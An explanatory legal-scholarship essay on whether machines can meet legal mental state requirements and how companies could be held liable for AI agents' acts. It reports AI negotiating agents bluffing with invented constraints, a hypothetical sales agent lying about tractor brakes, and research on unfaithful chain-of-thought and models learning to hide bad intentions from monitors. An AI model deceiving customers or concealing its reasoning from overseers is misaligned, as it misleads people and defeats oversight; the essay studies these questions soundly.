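# Jeanne Fromer and Mala Chatterjee on legal mental states and machine agency

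## The argument that a machine can meet a legal mental state requirement

A mental state requirement is a rule that gives conduct a legal consequence only if the actor had a certain state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. Criminal law, contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) contain many such rules, and the judges and legislators who made them were thinking of human beings. Machines now do many of the things these rules govern, such as copying songs, setting prices, driving cars and writing about public figures. If a rule requires a state of mind that no machine can have, a business may be able to avoid the rule by giving the task to a machine.

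*Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019), an essay by Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues against the blanket rule that machines cannot have mental states for legal purposes. Chatterjee, now an associate professor at Columbia Law School, was a graduate student at New York University when she explained the argument on the legal podcast *Ipse Dixit*. Fromer is a professor of intellectual property law at New York University who did graduate research in artificial intelligence before she turned to law, according to the Engelberg Center's profile of her.

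Fromer and Chatterjee argue that some legal mental state requirements may concern only what a mental state does, and that a machine might do the same thing without feeling anything. They do not argue that any machine has a mind.

### Mental states in the law

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a prohibited act. Someone who takes a stranger's suitcase, honestly believing it is their own, is not a thief. Clarida (2025), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, gives an example from tort law. A passenger who loses balance when a subway car lurches and falls on someone else has not committed battery, however bad the injury, because battery is an intentional touching. In contract law, one party has to accept the other's offer, and under the usual American rule, people cannot accept an offer they don't know about. Someone who returns a lost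 dog without knowing about the reward therefore has no contractual claim to it.

All of these presuppose volition, the mental state that causes a willed action. Reflexes and spasms don't count as acts because volition doesn't cause them. According to Chatterjee and Fromer, even strict liability, which holds people liable for harm regardless of intent or carelessness, presupposes volition. A ruling that machines can never have volition would therefore go further than a ruling that they can never have criminal intent, because nothing a machine did would count as an act.

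The argument also draws on agency law, in which an agent acts on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The standard case is an employee acting for an employer, who is usually legally responsible for wrongs the employee commits on the job. Chatterjee and Fromer want to show that a machine could sometimes fill the employee's role.

### What a mental state does and how it feels

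The philosophical half of the argument starts from a thought experiment in John Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rule book in English that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols he receives. People outside pass him questions, and by following the rules he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the Chinese.

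Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols by their shape, which does not amount to understanding. In Scientific American (1990), he said he was arguing against "strong AI", the view that thinking is only the manipulation of formal symbols.

Daniel Dennett and others reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Others, including David Chalmers and Paul and Patricia Churchland, think a program that reproduced the workings of a brain might well be conscious, whether or not following a rule book could produce consciousness. An early abstract of the Essay, under Fromer's name, drew on this debate about what counts as the system and suggested that the volition the law requires could be located in a business as a whole, including its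 machines. The published Essay relies instead on a less contested distinction, which both Searle and his critics take seriously.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers distinguished the functional properties of mental states from their phenomenal, or conscious, properties. A state's functional properties are what causes it and what behaviour it produces. Its phenomenal properties are how it feels to the one who has it. Pain has both kinds, since damage to the body typically causes it, it makes people recoil and say "ow", and it hurts. A functional property can exist without a phenomenal one, as when a thermometer detects heat as a person does but doesn't feel it. Chalmers also argued that one can conceive of a being with every functional property of a human mind and no experience.

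Chatterjee and Fromer do not have to settle whether a machine could ever be conscious, which is what Searle and his critics disagree about. They need only show that function and feeling are different properties and that a machine could in principle have the functional ones. Searle grants the second point, at least for conversation, because he describes the room's answers as indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If a legal rule concerns function alone, a machine that performs the function meets the rule, whether or not it is conscious. Courts have never had to decide whether a rule concerns function or feeling, because the two normally occur together in human beings.

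Searle's argument is not a perfect fit, though, because it was about understanding and intentionality, the way a thought is *about* something, which is not obviously the same as feeling. Chatterjee and Fromer admit in note 8 that some mental states, including intentional states, may be neither conscious nor functional in their sense, and they leave it to future work whether those should ever matter in law. This gap is important because to know that goods are stolen is to have a thought about those goods. A critic could therefore agree that feeling is irrelevant to legal knowledge and still deny that a machine knows anything.

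### Two questions and a test case

Chatterjee and Fromer first ask whether a mental state requirement, given the purpose of that area of law, concerns conscious properties or functional ones. If it concerns functional properties, they then ask which capacities count. They expect the answers to differ between requirements, and they work through one copyright requirement in detail.

American copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works. Infringement is a strict liability wrong, so a person can infringe without knowing or intending it. But many courts require "volitional conduct" before they will hold a defendant directly liable. Direct liability means being liable as the one who made the copy rather than as someone who helped. The requirement dates from *Netcom*, a 1995 case in which the Church of Scientology sued over a former minister's posts to an early internet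 discussion network. An internet provider's servers had copied the posts automatically, and a federal court in California declined to hold the provider directly liable because "some element of volition or causation" was missing.

The contrast between people and machines became explicit in the Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). The cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its central servers instead of on a box at home. The judges held that the customer, not Cablevision, made each copy. They reasoned that a human employee who received the customer's request would operate the equipment volitionally, whereas a machine "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". Courts have not treated volition consistently. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held a streaming service liable without mentioning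 volition, over a dissent that objected to the omission.

Chatterjee and Fromer test the Second Circuit's reasoning in *Cartoon Network* by imagining an internet in which people replace the servers. Each person's job is to copy whatever arrives and pass it on towards its destination. This internet would be very slow, but it would do the same thing as the real one. By the court's logic, it would have volition at every node, while the real internet has none.

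That does look arbitrary, but the example proves a little less than it seems to. A person at a node could refuse to copy, which an ordinary server cannot do. The two networks therefore differ in what their parts can do, even though they produce the same output. Chatterjee and Fromer later base their own test on this difference.

The main reason to think that copyright liability doesn't depend on conscious experience is copyright's purpose. On the dominant American view, copyright exists to give authors an incentive to create, which it does by making unauthorised copying expensive. An incentive can work on anything that responds to it in the right way, conscious or not. In any case, the business behind the machine would pay, rather than the machine itself, and it is hard to see why the business's liability should depend on whether its machine has experiences.

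Chatterjee and Fromer also point to the doctrine of subconscious copying. Courts have held songwriters liable for copying tunes without realising it, including Michael Bolton, over an Isley Brothers song, and George Harrison, over "He's So Fine". This suggests that if liability doesn't require awareness of the copying, it may not require any other awareness either. But Bolton was consciously writing a song. Chatterjee and Fromer concede that "subconscious" in these cases means only that the copier was unaware of copying, while a machine may have no experience of any kind.

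Fromer and Chatterjee read the volition requirement as ensuring that the actor had a chance to pause, evaluate the act and decline it. A machine therefore has *functional volition*, their term for machine capacities that serve the legal purpose of volition, if it can assess whether a requested item is likely to be the kind of thing copyright covers and can refuse to copy it on that basis. An office photocopier lacks functional volition because it copies whatever is on the glass when someone presses the button, but a bot that fetches songs on request could have it. According to the early abstract, having the capacity is enough, even if the machine never uses it. Courts similarly treat a human employee's copying as volitional even when the employee copies without thinking.

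Far fewer machines qualify as volitional if volition includes the capacity to make a plausible fair use judgment and act on it. Fair use is the defence that permits some unauthorised copying, and deciding it involves weighing factors such as the significance of the part copied and the effect on the market for the original. Chatterjee and Fromer drew on the legal scholar Dan Burk, who doubted that algorithms could decide fair use properly, and concluded in 2019 that on this reading a functionally volitional machine "remains far off". Language models now write fair use analyses on request, so the doubt today is about how good the judgments are. There is still a case for not requiring this capacity, because a copy shop clerk counts as volitional under *Cartoon Network* and no court has asked whether the clerk understands fair use.

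Chatterjee and Fromer do not choose between the two bars. Either one gives providers a reason to build cruder machines if a machine that can assess and decline exposes its provider to liability and a cruder one does not. Chatterjee and Fromer recognize this problem and consider making machines flag material for human review, which might defeat the purpose of automation. They also admit some sympathy for rethinking the volition requirement itself.

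An older case, *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), also fits their test badly. Employees of a property listings site looked over the photographs that users uploaded and clicked a button to accept them. The employees were able to assess the photographs and decline them, yet the Fourth Circuit refused to hold the site directly liable. The judges thought the check was too cursory to matter and noted that it tended, if anything, to reduce infringement. Chatterjee and Fromer mention the decision in a note as one that made the issue less clear.

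### Whether volition in copyright is a mental state at all

Many copyright lawyers would reject the Essay's choice of test case. Clarida, who does not cite the Essay, argues that "volition" in these decisions just means proximate cause, the tort lawyer's term for a cause important enough to carry legal responsibility. The Ninth Circuit adopted this reading in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Two senior judges of the Second Circuit disagreed about it at length in *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019). Jon Newman equated volition with causation, while John Walker, who had written the *Cartoon Network* opinion, insisted that they are different. For Clarida, Cablevision and its customers all acted volitionally in the ordinary sense, but the customer's later, independent choice broke the chain of causes. The Essay weakens its position by leaving the words "or causation" out of its quotation from *Netcom*.

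Chatterjee and Fromer answer this point in note 81, where they hold that the two readings are equivalent. On their view, one must know what counts as the provider's action before asking whether that action was the proximate cause of a copy, and something counts as an action because of a volitional mental state in the provider or its machine.

This reply works only if the machine's copying must itself be an action, and Clarida thinks it need not be. People who keep wild animals or work with dynamite are liable for the resulting harm, and courts don't consider whether the dynamite had volition. He would treat AI the same way. If he is right, copyright was a poor test case, but the two questions would still apply to requirements that nobody can restate in terms of causation, such as intent to defraud.

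The dispute has mattered more since March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), a company is now contributorily liable for someone else's infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. When the *Cartoon Network* judges read direct liability narrowly, they relied on contributory liability to cover cases their reading left out. Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026), which does not cite the Essay either, urges courts to stop asking who pressed the button and to use proximate cause to hold those who design and run automated systems liable.

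Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, considers how AI developers' precautions might factor into the analysis. Under Chatterjee and Fromer's test, precautions could count against the developer, because a filter that recognises protected works and refuses to reproduce them gives a machine the capacity that makes it functionally volitional.

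### The closing hypothesis

Fromer and Chatterjee end the Essay with a hypothesis about law in general, which they call preliminary and credit to a suggestion from Erick Sam. Consciousness may matter where the law treats the actor as a rightsholder, as in copyright authorship, or as an autonomous and responsible agent, as in criminal punishment. Function may be all that matters where the law seeks only to protect other people's rights or interests from the actor, as in copyright infringement.

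These categories can overlap. Criminal law both punishes offenders and protects other people from them, so anyone applying the hypothesis to a crime would first have to decide which of those purposes the mental state requirement serves.

Chatterjee and Fromer did not defend the hypothesis, say which capacities copyright really requires, or take up intentionality. They also did not settle whether a being without experience could be morally responsible, but they doubt that the answer is obviously no, since a machine with all the functional properties of a human could do something equivalent to moral deliberation. If a machine is an agent, it must also have a principal, and they acknowledge in note 133 that they have not explained what mental states, or what else, a person or company needs to be one. They suggest only that the conditions are probably different from, and perhaps weaker than,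 what courts now demand of technology providers under the volition requirement.

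## Holding companies liable for what their AI systems do

Suppose a used farm machinery dealer replaces a sales clerk with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions. A customer asks whether a tractor has new brakes. The agent says it does, although the dealer's service records, which the agent can search, show that the brakes are twenty years old. The customer buys the tractor and then has to spend thousands of dollars on brakes.

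If a human clerk had read the records and lied, the customer could sue for fraud. Fraud requires, roughly, that the speaker knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and wanted the customer to rely on it. The dealer would be liable along with the clerk, even if no manager knew about the lie. But an employer is liable in this way only if the employee is. In *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), the District of Columbia's highest court described the employer's liability as "limited to that of the servant". A dealer with an AI agent can therefore argue that a machine doesn't know or want anything, so nobody committed fraud and the dealer isn't liable for it.

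### A machine in the clerk's place

The last part of the Essay contains an answer to this argument. Chatterjee and Fromer think a machine with the functional properties a legal rule requires could count, under agency law, as the agent of the company that deploys it. The company would then be liable for the machine's actions as it is for an employee's. The machine itself would owe nothing. It has no money, rights or legal personality, and they don't propose to give it any. Even someone who thinks only conscious beings can be responsible for their own actions can accept this, because the responsible party is the company.

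Chatterjee and Fromer's two questions also apply to fraud, though they don't discuss it. The knowledge requirement separates liars from people who make honest mistakes, and a lie harms the customer just as much whether or not the liar feels anything. So the requirement probably depends on function rather than conscious experience.

It is harder to say which capacities would count. Suppose we can tell from the AI agent's logs that it retrieved the brake record and then worded its answer so as not to lose the sale. That answer looks like the functional equivalent of a lie, because the record shaped what the agent did and it could have given the true answer. If it never opened the record and only produced a likely-sounding sentence, it was more like a clerk who guesses. A critic can still object that the agent lacks intentionality and so had no thoughts about brakes in either case.

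The main legal obstacle is a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law that courts often follow, though they don't have to. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program can't be an agent because an agent must be a person, meaning something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, and because programs are at present only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which would make a malfunctioning AI agent a faulty tool.

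Chatterjee and Fromer reply, in note 128, that the position "may warrant reconsideration" in light of their argument and the direction of AI technology. That deals with the point about instrumentalities better than with the point about persons. A machine that looks up records and selects what to tell a customer is not much like a cash register. But no amount of functional knowledge turns it into a holder of rights and duties, and the Restatement also defines agency as a relationship to which the agent consents. Their argument needs courts to drop these conditions when the only reason to call a machine an agent is to make a company pay. (Giving the machine legal duties of its own would be another way round the problem, but it is a different proposal.)

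Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, suggests a new legal category for machines, "pure legal agents", whose acts have legal consequences for the people who deploy them but not for the machines. Huberman admits that the comparison with employment is imperfect. An employer can seek reimbursement from a careless employee, and a victim can sue the employee directly, but neither makes sense with a machine that isn't a legal person.

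### Liability without any intention in the machine

In the same note, Chatterjee and Fromer cite an unpublished manuscript by the legal scholar Anat Lior for the idea that a machine can be its deployer's agent. The published version, Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), supports their result for nearly the opposite reason. Lior treats AI systems as agents while rejecting the idea that they have intentions, desires or thoughts of their own. Lior argues that the company should pay because the AI system can't, and because the company is the one that can train it, monitor it and buy insurance. Lior also responds to comment e by pointing out that its phrase "at present" dates from 2006 and the technology has changed since.

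Lior says more than Chatterjee and Fromer about who the principal is. In Lior's view, this depends on who was best able to supervise and direct the AI system in the circumstances. In one example, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping mall's car park. The mall is probably the principal, since it chose the patrol route and could monitor the robot, but the designer shares the liability if it already knew about the fault and failed to update the software. This partly fills the gap that Chatterjee and Fromer acknowledged in note 133, by looking at control without mentioning the principal's mental states.

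Under Lior's approach, the tractor dealer would have to pay whether or not the AI agent had opened the brake record. The dealer also could not argue that the AI agent was acting for its own purposes rather than doing its job, as employers sometimes can about employees, because in Lior's view an AI system does nothing outside its work.

This is simple and good for the customer, but stricter than the law on employees, under which an employer doesn't usually pay when a careful employee makes an unavoidable mistake. Lior accepts that the comparison fails here and concludes that the company's liability is primary, since there is no liable agent. The change has a practical drawback, because a company can insure itself against vicarious liability (liability for someone else's wrong) in cases where it can't insure against primary liability.

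It also doesn't give the customer a claim for fraud. Employers are not normally liable for employees' intentional torts, but there are exceptions, including one for employees who wanted to serve the employer. Lior argues in note 297 that the exceptions all apply to AI. But the exception about motive seems hard to apply to something that, on Lior's own account, has no desires.

Huberman objects to making deployers pay for every harm their machines cause, because tort law doesn't make even employers pay for every harm their employees cause. The alternative is to judge the machine's outward conduct by the standard for a human being. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has driven negligently if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign, and no court needs to examine the software. Huberman is concerned with accidents that injure people or damage property, but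 the test extends easily to the tractor case. A reasonable clerk would have checked the records before answering, so the dealer is liable for a careless answer. The test can't determine whether the answer was also dishonest, and Huberman warns against attributing mental states to machines at all.

### Treating the machine as if it had intentions

Dishonesty is the harder case, and Ayres and Balkin (2024) address it directly in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They do not cite the Essay, and they start from the view it set out to challenge, that AI programs, or at least current ones, don't have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by using AI.

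They propose two remedies, both familiar from other areas of law. A court can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. Either way, a person or company pays, and replacing a human with a machine doesn't lower anyone's duty of care.

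A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In 2019, Chatterjee and Fromer asked whether a bot could have actual malice. Ayres and Balkin think the question makes no sense for a language model, and that the law doesn't need to answer it. Their best argument is that this subjective mental state requirement exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence people, and a language model has no such fear.

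This approach is close to the Essay's own, since it begins with the purpose of the rule, but it reaches a conclusion the Essay doesn't. The requirement exists to protect human speakers, not because of how a mental state functions or feels, so it serves no purpose when the speaker is a machine.

Companies that run language models fear lawsuits and might respond by making their systems refuse to discuss politicians. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of listeners and reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker just because an audience wanted to hear the speech. That is true of deliberate lies, but the worry about silencing people has always been about honest mistakes.

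For torts that require intent, the two remedies can lead to opposite results. Language models are known to sometimes produce falsehoods, and a customer's reliance on a sales agent's answer is foreseeable. If a court presumes that the AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences, the dealer has committed fraud even if the AI agent never found the brake record. If the court instead asks whether the dealer behaved reasonably, a dealer who tested the system thoroughly is not liable, even if the AI agent found the record and worded its answer to hide it.

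Ayres and Balkin would ascribe intentions "where necessary", which doesn't settle the choice. Their presumption is also looser than the rule they cite for it. That rule, in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, treats a consequence as intended when the actor knows that it is certain or substantially certain to follow. For defamation, they choose a reasonableness standard and compare the language model to a badly designed product. Applying that standard to the tractor case would turn fraud into a kind of negligence. The customer would probably recover the cost of the brakes, but the law would no longer distinguish a system that deceives customers from one that makes mistakes.

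### Intent as a legal tool

Contract law already allows a machine to form a contract without having a mental state. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, lets "electronic agents" make contracts. Under Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote, the contract is valid "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". If a car dealer's AI agent agrees on a price with a buyer's AI agent, there is a contract, although a person can't normally accept an offer without knowing about it. A court doesn't have to decide whether either machine understood the offer. But the Act is about forming contracts, and it doesn't settle whether the dealer's AI agent lied about the brakes.

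*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), which doesn't cite the Essay either, extends the same reasoning to the rest of the law. In their view, the dealer's decision to deploy the system supplies the intent that a contract needs, because legal intent has never depended on what anyone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The Virginia court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool for deciding when legal consequences follow, who deserves blame and which risks need closer control.

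They divide the subject into three layers. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person with rights, and they say it is not. Attribution concerns whether the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and which human or company is then responsible. Governance covers practical arrangements such as liability rules, regulation and insurance. Because status and attribution are separate, a court can find that an AI agent's statement was intentional in tort law without implying that the agent can own property or have the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

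For attribution, they offer five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because children use it

They tested the first two with experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers' set-up kept removing software it needed, blocking access to files, creating conflicts over network ports or corrupting its settings. In 50 trials with different mixes of these failures, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. Oddly, it finished the job most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, perhaps because it then couldn't patch its original plan and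 had to start afresh, sometimes in another programming language.

In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted number of rounds, and the final terms included provisions that were not in either side's instructions. The agents also consistently bluffed, claiming budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

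Gervais and Nay acknowledge that these were controlled tests that don't represent all AI systems, and that they show nothing about consciousness or moral agency. The results also call for caution because Gervais and Nay don't name the model they tested, don't give rates for the surprising result about completion, and had no human comparison group. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran the experiments with little human steering, and also did the preliminary evaluation of whether the AI system being tested had stuck to its goal.

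Still, the bluffing matters for the tractor sale, because a dealer who tells an AI agent to get the best price can't easily claim to be surprised when it says something false to close the deal. Gervais and Nay point out that under ordinary agency law, a principal is generally liable for misrepresentations that an agent makes within the scope of its authority. They would probably treat the statement about the brakes as intentional and attribute it to the dealer, who gave the AI agent broad discretion and presented it to customers as a representative. Unlike Huberman's test, their approach can cover fraud. But they don't say how much weight each factor carries, so a dealer would find it hard to predict the result.

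Gervais and Nay, like Chatterjee and Fromer, call their account of intent "functional". Chatterjee and Fromer are referring to what a state does in a mind or a machine, such as making it avoid a question about brakes, whereas Gervais and Nay are referring mainly to what the concept of intent does for the law.

The difference lies in the factors, since a court cannot learn what state an AI system was in from the age of its users or from the fact that nobody can explain its behaviour. If the same AI agent sold toys to children, Gervais and Nay would be more willing to treat a false statement as intentional, but Chatterjee and Fromer would have no reason to be, because the machine's states would be the same. Chatterjee and Fromer do use the purpose of a legal rule to determine which capacities count, but then they check whether the machine has them.

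Gervais and Nay also describe AI systems as having "functional intentionality", which is closer to the Essay's usage, and they have an answer to Searle that Chatterjee and Fromer lack. Searle held that whatever meaning a computer's states have comes from its designers. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required intent to be original, since a corporation's intent also comes from other people. But those people had thoughts about the matter, and in the tractor case there may be no such person.

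### Whether liability would reward cruder machines

Chatterjee and Fromer worry that their own test would reward companies for building cruder machines. This worry is serious in copyright, where adding a filter could expose a provider to direct liability.

Ayres and Balkin's plan for copyright would have the opposite effect, because the filter would protect the company. An AI company could claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering prompts and outputs and removing material when copyright owners ask. Their plan is better on this point and needs no theory of machine volition, but it would require a considerable change to fair use law.

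The tractor dealer has less to gain from a crude machine. An AI agent that can't search the service records can't functionally know about the old brakes, so a fraud claim based on the agent's knowledge would fail. But the customer could sue for negligence, because a careful dealer doesn't let a system answer questions about brakes when the system can't check the answers. The manufacturer may also face product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed claims to proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. As Gervais and Nay read the decision, the judge focused on the company's design choices and the foreseeable risk of emotional dependence, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

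Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which Gervais and Nay discuss in the context of criminal law, courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge. A court could apply the same reasoning to a dealer who deliberately chose an ignorant AI agent, although the guilty state of mind would then be the dealer's, not the machine's.

The dealer might still avoid the additional liability that fraud carries over negligence, which can include punitive damages. That could tempt some firms to use an AI agent that can't look anything up, but such an agent will probably also sell fewer tractors.

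## Giving AI agents legal duties without rights

The tractor dealer has one argument that the AI agent's logs can't refute. An employer is liable for an employee's fraud because the employee broke the law, and a machine can't break a law that doesn't apply to it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) think AI agents should owe legal duties of their own and, at least where the stakes are high, the law should require them to be designed to refuse illegal orders. They worry most about governments using AI agents, because obedient machines might carry out orders that human officials would refuse, and immunity rules often block lawsuits afterwards.

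Many legal duties presuppose a state of mind, and this is where they draw on the Essay.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity a *legal actor* if the law treats some actions as its own and imposes duties on it. A legal person also has rights. Duties and rights usually go together, but the law already protects small children and people in comas while imposing few or no duties on them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity could also have duties without rights, because it can owe a duty if it can work out what the law requires and change its behaviour accordingly, whether or not it has interests that deserve protection.

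The only historical precedent they know of is slavery, under which people had duties and no rights. They mention it for completeness and reject it as a model. They say there are no later examples because, until now, every being able to respond to legal reasoning was human and so entitled to rights.

They think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing. This ability is close to functional volition, the capacity to assess an act and decline it, except that the machine has to assess legality in general, not just whether a song is the kind of thing copyright covers.

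A simpler option would be to leave the law unchanged and say that an AI agent "broke the law" whenever a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe this as one way to set a standard for AI systems. They find some support for it in recent California and New York statutes, which refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

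O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the fictive approach and prefers actual duties for three reasons. AI agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or erasing their own memories, and courts would struggle to decide how the law would treat a human who did them. Legislators may also want rules that apply only to AI agents, which a human couldn't break even in theory. Finally, employer-style liability works only if a court can say that the AI agent itself committed a tort.

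That would only partly answer the tractor dealer. The *Restatement* comment that excludes computer programs from agency requires an agent to be able to hold rights as well as owe duties. A legal actor can owe duties but not hold rights, so courts or legislators would still have to change agency law.

### Whether an AI agent can have a state of mind

Under the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute, people are generally guilty only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. All of these except negligence depend on what was going on in the person's mind. If AI agents have no mental states, they can't violate most of the duties that O'Keefe and colleagues want to give them. O'Keefe and colleagues attribute this objection to Ayres and Balkin.

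Their first answer cites the Essay twice. Note 184 lists it with three other works to show that many philosophers and legal scholars think it appropriate to attribute certain mental states to AI systems. Note 185 cites it alone for a stronger claim, that many mental states named in the law "are plausibly understood as functional properties".

The stronger claim goes beyond what Chatterjee and Fromer established. In the pages cited in note 185, they defend a functional reading of one requirement, volition in copyright, and leave the others open until someone has examined the purpose of each. O'Keefe and colleagues don't examine those purposes. For intention, they rely instead on the philosopher Michael Bratman and suggest that an intention is, at least in large part, a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what would frustrate it. Developers arguably try to create such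 dispositions when they train AI systems on human ratings or written principles.

Someone who is certain that AI agents feel nothing can accept this, because an observer can find out whether an agent has a plan by looking at what it does when circumstances change, without considering its feelings.

The account also helps explain intentionality, which Chatterjee and Fromer left for later, because a plan to sell a tractor is about a tractor. It won't persuade a follower of Searle, who would say the plan has meaning only for the people reading the logs. It doesn't explain knowledge, which the tractor customer needs to prove.

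Statutory wording could be another obstacle. The Model Penal Code defines purpose as a person's "conscious object" and recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk. The drafters were presumably distinguishing people who notice a risk from people who don't, and had no reason to think about beings without experience, but a court could still read "conscious" literally, as requiring experience.

O'Keefe and colleagues also have a pragmatic answer, which would be to adopt whichever way of inferring or imputing mental states best protects life, liberty and the rule of law, whatever the truth about machine minds. This is close to Gervais and Nay's view of intent as a legal tool, and it departs from the Essay in the same way.

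### Finding out what an AI agent knew

Courts infer a human defendant's mental state from circumstances because they can't observe it directly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI. An AI agent might count as knowing any information someone gave it while it was working, and perhaps also what its developers taught it in later training or what appeared often in its original training data. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with the rule that a corporation has notice of what is in its own records. The instructions the agent received and the methods its developers used to steer it would be strong evidence of its intent.

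This rule may attribute knowledge too readily. It implies that an AI agent that retrieved the brake record knew about the brakes, but an agent can retrieve a thousand pages to answer one question, and we wouldn't say that a clerk who had just received a thousand pages knew every line. On a functional view, it matters whether the record had any effect, for instance whether the answer would have been different without it.

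It may also be unclear which machine had the knowledge. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a "single" AI agent is often a collection of instances that run on several models and can copy themselves, merge and disappear. If one instance found the brake record and another wrote to the customer, perhaps neither of them lied. A court would have to decide whether the legal actor was one instance or the whole group before it could decide what the actor knew.

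Another source of evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. If the AI agent wrote that its answer would mislead the customer, that is good evidence that it knew, which would support an inference of intent. In a note, they warn against inferring a lack of knowledge or intent from a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

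Research supports the warning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to its actual reasoning. In one, three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, but the researchers tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Another found that unfaithful reasoning is also frequent in more natural settings. A third showed that a model can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

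The most capable models are becoming harder to monitor through their chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its GPT-6 Astra can be monitored this way, and said the model can complete many more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its chain of thought is still legible and informative.

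Davies and Bearman also warn that if developers penalise particular content in the chain of thought during training, a model may learn to hide bad intentions without changing what it does. A company that trained a sales agent this way could remove the evidence of its lying without stopping it from lying. Customers may never see the evidence anyway, since developers have reasons to keep raw chains of thought private, such as preventing competitors from training models on them. A written admission is still useful, but its absence shows even less than it did when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote.

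Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, might eventually overcome this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues hope it will reveal whether a model foresaw a consequence, which would correspond to knowledge, or treated it as a reason to act, which would correspond to intent. They cite a 2025 proposal by Chalmers for a "thought logging system" that would record as many as possible of an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar states over time. Those are the intentional states that Chatterjee and Fromer set aside in note 8. But Chalmers proposed the system as a challenge for researchers, and nobody has built it, so courts can't use it.

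O'Keefe and colleagues would let judges and juries weigh all the evidence together rather than rely on just one of these methods, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes for corporations. They think some cases will be easy. If an AI agent repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its principal, few people would deny that in some sense it intended to get the money.

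### Tests for machine intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose, roughly, that an AI system intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had the outcome already been certain. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) illustrates this with a user who tells GPT-4 they are having a heart attack. GPT-4 tells the user to call an ambulance. If its advice changes when the user says an ambulance is already on the way, it intended the user to call one. The same paper builds benchmarks from the definition and concludes that language models can exhibit consistent intentions.

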